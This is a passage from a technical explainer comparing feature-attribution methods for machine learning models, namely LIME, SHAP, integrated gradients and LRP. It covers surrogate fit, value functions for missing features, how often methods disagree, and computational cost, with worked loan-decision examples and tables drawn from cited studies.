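A surrogate that can bend should fit better still. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, propose HF-LIME, which draws samples from a ball around the input and fits a sum of hinge functions. Each hinge is flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other. They compared it with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but keeps a straight surrogate. The tests covered five tabular datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. On average, LEMON's typical error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. Most of the gain therefore came from better sampling rather than from the bends. These are the typical errors (root mean squared)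 for a neural network on the wine data:

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

LIME's error of 0.811 is worse than that of always guessing a probability of 0.5, which can never be off by more than 0.5. An error this large suggests that LIME's surrogate was not only too linear but also fitted to samples very different from the test samples.

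Shrestha and colleagues say that the hinged surrogate is about as interpretable as a linear one, but they tested only its accuracy. The claim is plausible for one feature, since a rule like "each of the first two missed payments lowers the score by 8 points, and later ones have no effect" is easy to follow. Because ten features with several bends each, plus interactions, would be much harder to read, HF-LIME combines the hinge coefficients into one score per feature, which can lose the information the bends added. If it sums them, a feature with a straight-line effect can score zero. For example, the function x can be written as t + max(x − t, 0) − max(t − x, 0), and its two hinge coefficients, +1 and −1, cancel.

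Flexible surrogates do not always fit better, either. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* explained a neural network with linear surrogates, ordinary decision trees and trees with softened splits:

| Dataset | R², linear | R², tree | R², neural tree | Similarity between runs, linear | Similarity between runs, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
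| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fit best on seven of the eight datasets, and the linear surrogate fit best on the other, Ames Housing. The neural tree's explanations also varied more between runs. The paper attributes this to the tree's ability to pick up subtle patterns in each set of samples. But the tree could equally be fitting noise in those samples, which would be a reason to trust it less.

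### SHAP's scores can misfit too

SHAP's scores also define an additive model, which predicts the output for a coalition by adding up the scores of the features present. In the earlier two-feature example, the additive model predicts 20 and 10 for the single features, while the original model outputs 10 and 0. The two models match only when both features are present or neither is.

These are exact Shapley values, so more samples would not reduce the errors. The surrogate's R² over the four coalitions is 0.67. Lowering every prediction by 5 would leave an error of 5 for each coalition and raise R² to 0.83, but the surrogate would no longer match the model at the input.

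Feature 2 has a score of 10, yet adding it alone does not change the output. This can mislead a reader, although it is not a flaw in scores meant only to divide up a difference.

### Checking a surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in the original LIME paper that users should see an estimate of how well the surrogate fits. A single number is not enough for this. A more useful set of checks, most of them based on Burger's recommendations, is:

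1. Decide which inputs the explanation is supposed to cover, such as real applicants similar to this one, or hypothetical changes to this application.
2. Test the surrogate on new inputs of that kind, and report its error across the whole neighbourhood, close to the input and at the input itself. A flexible surrogate can look good on the samples used to fit it just by memorising them.
3. Compare those errors with the errors of a constant prediction.
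4. Look for impossible or very unusual samples.
5. Repeat the explanation with new samples, more samples and several kernel widths, and see whether the signs and the ranking change.

Burger advises against combining the results into one score and gives no universal threshold for passing, because the acceptable error depends on what is at stake. A sensible standard is that errors should be small compared with the differences the explanation reports. Suppose a surrogate for the lender's network assigns −12 points to missed payments and −9 to debt. If its predictions for similar applicants are typically 5 points off, it only weakly supports ranking missed payments first. It better supports the claim that both lowered the score, provided the signs stay the same across repeated runs.

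Even a surrogate that fits closely may not show which feature mattered. If debt and missed payments rise together among similar applicants, the surrogate can shift weight from one to the other with almost no loss of accuracy. Running the network on an application with only one of them changed would show whether that feature mattered.

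## Why the methods disagree about the same prediction

Suppose a lender offers each applicant the smaller of two amounts, the loan that their income would support and the loan that their collateral would support. One applicant's income supports 1, in units of $100,000, and their collateral supports 3. The model min(x₁, x₂) therefore returns 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the methods give these scores:

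| Method | Income, x₁ | Collateral, x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IG | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, all samples weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LIME, weight concentrated on the input | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The LIME rows use on/off features and no penalty on large weights. LRP gives (1, 0) under its basic rule, and either (1, 0) or (0, 1) under the positive-only rule, depending on how the network computes the minimum. All these scores are exact, so the differences don't come from sampling noise.

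### Which choice produces each answer

SHAP and LIME test the model at four points. The model returns 1 at (1, 3) and 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which income and collateral can be added. In either order, the first feature adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets 0.5.

If LIME weights all samples equally, a feature's score is the average output with the feature on (0.5) minus the average with it off (0). As the weight concentrates on the input, the sample with both features off loses influence fastest. A linear model can fit the other three samples exactly, so each feature's score approaches 1, the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. LIME's default sample weights for text already give each feature a score of 0.999.

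IG follows the line (t, 3t), where income is always the smaller amount. Along this line, the model's slope is 1 for income and 0 for collateral. IG never tests the model with one feature on and the other off.

SHAP and equally weighted LIME agree here only because there are two features. If a model outputs the smallest of three positive amounts, SHAP gives each feature 1/3 of the output and LIME gives each 1/4.

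An applicant who wants a larger loan would learn most from the attribution (1, 0), since only more income would raise the offer. But IG gives that answer partly because of the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), someone with the same income and no collateral, both IG and SHAP give all the credit to collateral, even though more collateral would still not raise the offer.

### Three meanings of a missing feature

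In the example, SHAP replaced absent features with zeros. Sarpong and Commey set out three common value functions:

$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S}),\qquad v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the actual values of the features in coalition $S$, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The fixed rule takes the absent values from one baseline input $x'$. The marginal rule draws them from the data regardless of $x_S$, and the conditional rule draws them only from cases that match $x_S$. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational".

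The marginal and conditional rules give the same scores if the features are independent. They can differ sharply if not. Suppose a form asks for monthly income and annual income, and the model uses only the first. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple version of this case. Two on/off features always have the same value, each is on in half the data, and the model returns x₁. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

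| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for x₁** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Score for x₂** | 0 | 0.25 |

The conditional rule splits the credit equally, as it did in Sundararajan and Najmi's y² example, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. This doesn't violate the dummy property because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the property holds for the value function, not the model. In the conditional column, adding x₂ to the empty coalition raises the value from 0.5 to 1, so x₂ is not a dummy there.

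### The dispute over correlated features

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the model's inputs. Although a person's income and debt may affect each other in unknown ways, the inputs cause the model's output, and an analyst can set one input while leaving the others alone. The marginal rule calculates the average effect of doing so. It keeps the absent features' correlations with one another and breaks only their link to the present ones.

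On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with the conditional rule but right to approximate it with the marginal rule. Researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately were therefore making it worse. Janzing and colleagues tested both rules on linear models, and the marginal scores had smaller errors. But the test could not have favoured the conditional rule, because they took a feature's weight times its distance from the average as the correct score, which is what the marginal rule gives for any linear model.

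The main argument for the conditional rule is that it never evaluates the model on combinations of values that could not occur. It can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a feature its developers left out. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years without using body mass index. The marginal rule gave body mass index a score of zero, while the conditional rule gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. A regulator could use such scores to look for stand-ins for a prohibited feature, although Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can find those too.

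They conclude that the right rule depends on the purpose, and give two examples. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. This was close to guaranteed, since setting a feature to its average in such a model changes the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal score. The example still shows that an applicant who follows the conditional ranking could reduce their predicted risk by less, because that ranking may start with features the model doesn't use.

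The second example used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit across the group. But marginal scores did about as well with an elastic net, a similar model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. So even for scientific discovery, changing the model may be better than changing the value function.

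The amount of credit that moves depends on how strongly the features are correlated. In Chen and colleagues' model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, their scores at (1, 1, 1) are 1, 2 and 3 under both the conditional and marginal rules. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional scores become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the marginal scores stay the same.

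The conditional rule also requires the analyst to estimate how the absent features vary for every coalition, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists as the rule's disadvantage. Exact matches in the data soon run out, so analysts have to choose whether to assume a distribution or fit one, and two people who both use the conditional rule can get different scores.

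*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of rule as controversial and calculates both kinds of score. For a refused applicant, the marginal rule seems clearly better, because crediting a feature the model doesn't use would point them to something that can't change the decision.

### Inputs that could never occur

However, the marginal rule can create off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. If an applicant is 22 and a background row has 30 years with one employer, SHAP will run the model on a 22-year-old with 30 years of service. Nothing in training determined how the model should respond to such an input.

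Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection to Shapley values in 2017 and speculated that such mixtures could distort the scores. IG has a similar problem. If a form records home ownership as 0 or 1, a straight path from 0 to 1 passes through values such as 0.4, which the field never takes.

In the example with two identical features, a model that returns x₁ and a model that returns x₂ give the same output for every real case. At (1, 1), the marginal rule gives them scores of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), because it evaluates the models on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never occur in the data. IG with a baseline of zeros gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its path stays on points where x₁ = x₂, but the gradient also depends on how the model behaves just off that path. The conditional rule gives both models (0.25, 0.25).

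An engineer may want to know which of the two inputs the model uses, and only off-distribution queries can reveal that. But in more complex models, much of a score may come from the model's arbitrary behaviour on inputs it will never receive in practice.

### An intrusion-detection study with valid queries

Network intrusion detection is a good setting for testing this, because traffic records follow strict rules. A connection's largest packet can't be smaller than its average packet, and a connection that doesn't use TCP can't have TCP flags. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) adapted four methods to respect such rules and tested them on four datasets, with a neural network, a random forest and boosted decision trees.

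For LIME and Kernel SHAP, they corrected each altered record before running the model on it. For IG and DeepLIFT, they replaced the all-zero baseline with a real training record close to the decision threshold. Their version of IG changes the numerical features gradually, then switches the categorical ones in single steps.

To measure fidelity, they replaced the top-ranked features with average values and checked whether larger scores went with larger changes in the output. A correlation of 1 would be perfect. These are the neural network's averages over the four datasets:

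| Method | Standard version | Rule-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| IG | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

Integrated gradients fell from second place to third, behind DeepLIFT. LIME's correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, including all four that used the neural network.

The researchers also ran LIME repeatedly on the same records and measured how much the sets of top features overlapped, with 1 meaning identical sets. The averages below for the first pair of datasets are calculated from their results:

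| Datasets | Standard LIME | Rule-aware LIME |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Valid queries raised LIME's overlap in all six settings on the first pair of datasets but ended its perfect repeatability on the second pair, which is the result El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise. Valid queries therefore removed a large difference between datasets that the standard version's samples had produced, and did not make LIME less repeatable in general.

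The study shows that conclusions about these methods depend on the queries, but it does not isolate the effect of invalid queries. Each adapted method applied the rules but also changed its sampling or baseline, and the researchers did not count how many of the standard queries broke the rules. Their fidelity test may also create invalid records because it fills in averages. Even a record that satisfies every rule may not resemble real traffic.

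### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Twenty-four said that the raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

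The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. The refused loan applicant's two SHAP explanations show how these measures work. Compared with the average applicant, the order is missed payments (−12), income (−10) and debt (−9). Compared with approved applicants, it is income (−15), missed payments (−14.4) and debt (−12).

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top two features that both lists include | 1 |
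| Sign agreement | The same, with matching signs | 1 |
| Rank agreement | The same, in matching positions | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, with matching signs and positions | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full orderings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

One method applied to one prediction can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the measure, just because the baseline changed.

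Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, IG, the plain gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They did not include LRP. They used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the scores, so most of the disagreement did not come from sampling noise.

For a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. Some of this increase is expected, because two methods can differ in more ways on longer lists.

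The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same large image regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for IG and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The size of the scored units may explain much of this difference.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also found low agreement, with average rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.31 on their four datasets. Those averages cover different models as well as different methods. But LIME and SHAP also disagreed when applied to the same neural network, with a correlation of −0.14 on one dataset.

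In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues used pairs of explanations for the defendant data, which they chose to cover various levels of agreement, and showed them to 25 researchers and practitioners. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When a disagreement involved Kernel SHAP, they chose that method 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, which don't depend on the explanation shown. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgment of plausibility.

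The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. These responses came from the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no answer, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. The group is small, but its answers show no sign of an accepted procedure.

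### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain much of this pattern. They show that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and IG, all fit a simple model $g$ to the original model $f$ near the input $x_0$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)\bigr].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two models after that change. The methods differ in the changes they make and in what the simple model has to match:

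| Method | Changes to the input | What the simple model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random shifts | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random shifts | Slopes |
| IG | Scaling the whole input by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Scaling by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Switching features off, with samples near the input weighted most | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switching features off, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |

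The IG row assumes a baseline of zeros. The slope of the output with respect to each feature's scaling factor is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, which can vary along the line from the baseline to the input. A linear model has constant slopes, and the constant that minimizes the average squared difference from a varying slope is the average of that slope. The best-fitting weight is therefore $x_i$ times the average of $\partial f/\partial x_i$ along the line, which is IG's formula.

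The gradient and SmoothGrad estimate slopes, while the other four methods in the table estimate something like slope times value. The two groups can disagree even about a linear model whose formula is known. For the refused applicant, the slopes are 0.5 for income, −0.6 for debt and −8 for missed payments, while slope times value gives +20, −27 and −16. Ranked by absolute size, missed payments come first by slope but last by slope times value, and the rank correlation between the two lists is −0.5. Krishna and colleagues found the same division in their data on defendants and credit. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and IG with gradient times input, but pairs across the two groups disagreed.

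Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model is simple enough for $g$ to match, so no method is best for all purposes. They still recommend methods that recover a linear model's weights, which for continuous data means the gradient, SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME. That advice suits someone who wants to know how sensitive the model is, but a lender who has to divide up a 31-point gap needs each weight multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline, rather than the weight alone.

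The framework is incomplete for this comparison because its eight methods do not include LRP, and DeepLIFT does not fit its scheme. Sarpong and Commey's survey covers both by adding the rule for passing relevance between layers to its list of choices that lead to disagreements, alongside the value function, the baseline, the path and the distribution of altered inputs.

### When a disagreement is informative

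A user can learn little about the model from a difference between two explanations until the settings match. Both explanations should cover the same output, use the same features and baseline, and estimate the same kind of quantity. Each should also stay the same when the user adds samples or steps. If the disagreement then disappears, it came only from the settings.

A disagreement that remains can reveal interactions in the model or correlations in the data. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, SHAP and IG with the same single baseline both give feature $i$ the score $f_i(x_i)-f_i(x'_i)$. When their scores differ, as they do for min(x₁, x₂), the features must interact. Features can also interact when the scores agree, since both methods split the product x₁x₂ equally against a baseline of zeros. A gap between marginal and conditional SHAP scores is a sign of correlated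 features.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between methods to interactions and correlations between features, then divides the data into regions where these influences are weak and the methods agree. In the loan example, one region would contain applicants whose offers are limited by income, and another would contain those whose offers are limited by collateral.

Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. In the intrusion study, the rule-aware versions of IG and DeepLIFT had rank correlations above 0.9 on three of the four datasets, but they explained the same network and their baselines were chosen by the same rule. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable level of agreement. A developer who can adjust agreement this way can't treat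 it as independent confirmation that the explanations are right.

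## Speed, and which models each method can explain

Running several methods on one prediction takes little compute for a single applicant and a small network. It takes far more when a lender has to explain thousands of decisions a day, or when the model is a large language model, because Kernel SHAP may run the model hundreds of thousands of times per prediction, while LRP runs it about once.

### Counting passes

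Counting passes through the model gives a comparison of speed that does not depend on the computer. The last two columns of the table show each method's count for tabular data with 30 features and for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. These counts use the original package's default sample sizes for LIME, the SHAP library's default of 2d + 2,048 coalitions for d features, and 50 steps for IG.

| Method | Access needed | Passes per explanation | What drives the cost | 30 columns | 224 × 224 image |
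|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs | One forward pass per sample | Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs, background data | Coalitions × background rows | Both | 210,800 | 102,400 |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs, background data | $2^d$ × background rows | Features | 107 billion | A number with 15,105 digits |
| IG | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass per step | Steps | 50 of each | 50 of each |
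| LRP | Layers, weights, activations | One forward and about one backward pass | Size of the network | 1 of each | 1 of each |

Both SHAP rows in the table use 100 background samples for the 30-column data. For the image, they use one background image and treat each of the 50,176 pixels as a feature, while LIME scores patches of pixels.

Suppose a forward pass takes 1 millisecond, a backward pass takes 2, and the computer runs them one at a time. Explaining one row of the 30-column table then takes 3 milliseconds with LRP, 0.15 seconds with IG, 5 seconds with LIME, three and a half minutes with Kernel SHAP, and more than three years with exact Shapley values. A graphics processor (GPU) can process many inputs at once, which speeds up LIME, SHAP and IG because their runs do not depend on one another.

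IG and LRP need no more passes when an input has more features, but users of LIME and SHAP usually group pixels. Grouping an image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels reduces Kernel SHAP's default sample to 2,440 coalitions. Computing exact Shapley values is still infeasible because 196 patches form about 10⁵⁹ coalitions.

IG loses much of its speed advantage if the user averages over many baselines. With 50 steps for each of 100 baselines, it needs 5,000 gradient calls, which equals LIME's default number of samples for tabular data.

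Sarpong and Commey give the amount of computation for sampled Kernel SHAP as the number of samples times the number of features. That omits the background rows, which multiply the computation by 100 in this example. The number of features matters less directly, because a model with more features needs more coalitions for the same accuracy.

### Models without a useful gradient

IG is fast, but that doesn't help if the model has no useful gradient. For example, suppose a decision tree has a single split and outputs 0 if x is below 0.5 and 1 if it is above. The output is flat on both sides of the split, so the gradient is 0 everywhere except at 0.5, where it does not exist. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, IG averages these zeros and gives x a score of 0, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Completeness fails, and taking more steps does not help. SHAP compares the outputs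 at the baseline and the input and gives x a score of 1.

Random forests average many such trees and boosted trees add them up, so both have the same problem. Replacing each jump with a steep curve restores the gradient but makes the integral hard to estimate. For 1/(1 + exp(−1000(x − 0.5))), the exact IG score is 1, but the slope is close to zero except within about 0.01 of the split. With 20 steps, one point lands on 0.5, where the slope is 250, and the estimate is 12.5. With 25 steps, the nearest points are 0.48 and 0.52, and the estimate is almost 0.

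LRP can handle the jump if it occurs inside a known layer, because its basic rule uses each input's contribution to a unit, not the slope of the unit's output. Bach and colleagues state that the rule therefore applies even to "non-differentiable or non-continuous neuron activations". Suppose a unit's only input is x, and the unit outputs 1 when x exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At x = 1, the unit has a relevance of 1, all of which goes to x. This assumes that the rule's denominator excludes the threshold, as in Bach and colleagues' basic formula.

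LRP can also explain layered models other than neural networks. Bach and colleagues applied it to image classifiers that count typical local patterns and pass the counts to a support vector machine. A developer could also rewrite a decision tree as layers of threshold units, but the LRP scores might then depend on how the developer arranged the layers.

### How TreeSHAP avoids listing coalitions

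Knowing a tree's structure makes exact Shapley values quick to compute. A tree of depth 6 tests at most six features on the path to any leaf, so no other feature can affect whether a record reaches that leaf.

Suppose SHAP compares an applicant with one background row. At each split, the record follows the applicant's value if the feature is present and the background row's value if it is absent. For a given leaf, let A be the set of features for which only the applicant's value leads towards the leaf, and B the set for which only the background value does. The record reaches the leaf when every feature in A is present and every feature in B is absent. (If neither value of some feature leads there, no coalition reaches the leaf and it can be ignored.)

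Let the leaf's output be $w$, and let A and B contain $a$ and $b$ features. A feature in A adds $w$ only if it arrives after the rest of A and before all of B. Counting the orders in which this happens, and doing the same for B, gives

$$\phi_i = w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for } i\in A,\qquad \phi_i = -w\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for } i\in B.$$

The lender adds 10 points for applicants with both a steady job and a guarantor. If the applicant has both and the background row has neither, $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ at the leaf worth 10 points, so each feature gets 10 × 1/2 = 5. By linearity, the software can add up these scores over all the leaves and trees, then average them over the background rows.

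TreeSHAP also has a version that needs no background rows. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each one. Sarpong and Commey state that TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 basic steps, whereas 30 features have more than a billion coalitions. The two versions use different value functions, so they can produce different scores for the same prediction even though both are exact.

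### Where exact scores are out of reach

A comparable shortcut is unlikely to exist for every model. Exact SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so a fast way to calculate the scores would also be a fast way to calculate the average. For many models, calculating the exact average over all possible inputs is very hard.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that when the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's expected output. Both are easy for linear regression and decision trees. For neural networks, and even for logistic regression, both belong to a class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm. With logistic regression, the difficulty comes from explaining the probability. The log odds are a linear function of the features, so explaining them instead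 avoids the problem.

Speed also depends on the value function. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) give fast algorithms for the marginal rule and for a single baseline on several kinds of model, even for some distributions in which neighbouring features depend on one another. The paper also proves that the same scores are hard to compute for many neural networks and for tree ensembles that decide by majority vote. TreeSHAP avoids the difficulty with tree ensembles by explaining the trees' total or average output. Because Shapley values are linear, it can compute the scores for each tree separately and then combine them.

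These results concern exact scores in the worst case. They do not rule out good estimates, or quick calculations for a particular network.

### Sampling error and better samples

Kernel SHAP's estimates vary between runs because each run draws different coalitions. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many coalitions. A small background dataset adds a separate error, which using more coalitions does not reduce. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 100 random background rows is typically off by 1.5 points.

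The error from sampling coalitions comes entirely from interactions between features. If the features' contributions add up, the regression fits every coalition exactly, and a few coalitions are enough to recover the exact scores. The three-feature loan formula would need only two well-chosen coalitions besides the empty and full ones.

Covert and Lee's improved Kernel SHAP draws coalitions in complementary pairs, so each feature is present in exactly one of the two. This removes the error caused by interactions between two features. In the earlier two-feature example, feature 1 alone gives an output of 10 and feature 2 alone gives 0. The difference of 10 equals the difference between their Shapley values, 20 and 10. Interactions among three or more features can still cause errors.

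*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes which coalitions the software draws. With 30 features, if the software samples according to the Shapley kernel, 26% of the draws contain just one feature or all but one, and only 1.7% contain 15. Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, gives each of the 29 coalition sizes a 3.4% chance. They prove that, for $d$ features, a number of coalitions roughly proportional to $d \log d$ is enough for an accurate estimate, though the guarantee is weaker when an additive model fits the coalitions badly. In their experiments, Leverage SHAP also beat the SHAP library's optimised version of Kernel SHAP.

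### Measured times

In the 2016 LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME, using 5,000 samples, took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction from Inception, an image network, took about 10 minutes.

Two more recent studies timed several methods on the same models. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did so in their work on network intrusion detection. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, compared a new method with existing ones on images, text and tables, using a machine with eight NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPUs. These are average times per explanation in milliseconds:

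| Study | Model and data | LIME | SHAP | IG | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Neural network, traffic records | 92.2 | 65.1 | 0.70 | – |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Random forest, traffic records | 127.3 | 13.9 | – | – |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Boosted trees (XGBoost), traffic records | 123.4 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet50, photographs | 137.3 | 69.6 | 110.6 | 8.1 |
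| Guo and colleagues | DeiT, photographs | 121.1 | 68.9 | 95.1 | 17.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Transformer, film reviews | 16.0 | 20.5 | 21.9 | – |
| Guo and colleagues | Small neural network, health survey | 16.1 | 37.6 | 2.8 | – |

IG was 132 times as fast as LIME on the intrusion network but only 1.2 times as fast on ResNet50, and it was slower on the film reviews. Much of this variation comes from the settings. Guo and colleagues used 10 samples for LIME and Kernel SHAP, and for IG they used 30 steps on images and 20 on text and tables. Ten samples cannot determine separate scores for 196 image patches, so the image explanations they timed for LIME and Kernel SHAP were too crude to use. At LIME's default of 1,000 samples for images, its time on ResNet50 could approach 14 seconds if it grew in proportion to the number of samples.

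Running time depends on more than the number of samples. LIME and Kernel SHAP ran the small health-survey network the same number of times, but Kernel SHAP took more than twice as long, so much of its time must have gone on other work, such as fitting the regression. Guo and colleagues also report that IG took 54 milliseconds on a recurrent network for news articles and 3 milliseconds on another for film reviews, although their set-up allowed longer inputs for the reviews. This difference probably comes more from the software or the timing procedure than from IG.

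El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report their hardware, software versions or explainer settings, which they say are needed for comparisons with other systems. The 0.10 milliseconds for boosted trees is most likely a TreeSHAP time, since Kernel SHAP could hardly be that fast. Their rule-aware version of SHAP took 1,991 milliseconds on the same kind of model, nearly 20,000 times as long, and their rule-aware version of IG took 55 milliseconds, compared with 0.70 for standard IG. Changing how a method chooses its queries can evidently affect running time far more than switching to a different method.

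For these reasons, running times from different papers do not show which method is faster. Readers can estimate the running time on their own model if a paper reports the number of passes, the settings and the time for a single pass.

### Explainers trained in advance

Training a second network to produce explanations can also cut the time per explanation. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) does this for Shapley values. During training, the method draws random inputs and coalitions and adjusts the second network to reduce the same weighted squared error that Kernel SHAP minimises for a single input. It needs no exact Shapley values as training examples. After training, an explanation takes one forward pass through the second network.

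Guo and colleagues trained DeepFaith's explainer on the output of existing methods. For DeiT, they ran 14 methods on 20,000 photographs and removed near-duplicate explanations and any that scored badly on one of ten fidelity measures. They trained the explainer first to imitate the remaining explanations, then to predict how DeiT's output changes when features are removed. The trained explainer takes 3.1 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 95.1 for IG, and runs without access to DeiT.

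DeepFaith takes a long time to prepare. By the paper's timings, running all 14 methods on one photograph takes 4.3 seconds, so running them on 20,000 photographs one after another takes about 24 hours. This excludes the time needed to score the explanations and train the explainer. Each later explanation takes 92 milliseconds less than with IG, so DeepFaith must produce more than 900,000 explanations to make up those 24 hours. Compared with LRP, which takes 17.5 milliseconds per explanation, it must produce nearly 6 million. Score-CAM accounts for most of the 24 hours, and leaving it out would lower the break-even point against IG to about 140,000 explanations.

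A bank that explains every card transaction could reach these numbers, but a researcher studying a few hundred predictions would not. The bank would also have to train a new explainer whenever it updated its model, because the old one would still describe the previous version. Sarpong and Commey point out that an earlier trained explainer adds another model that somebody has to validate.

### Large language models

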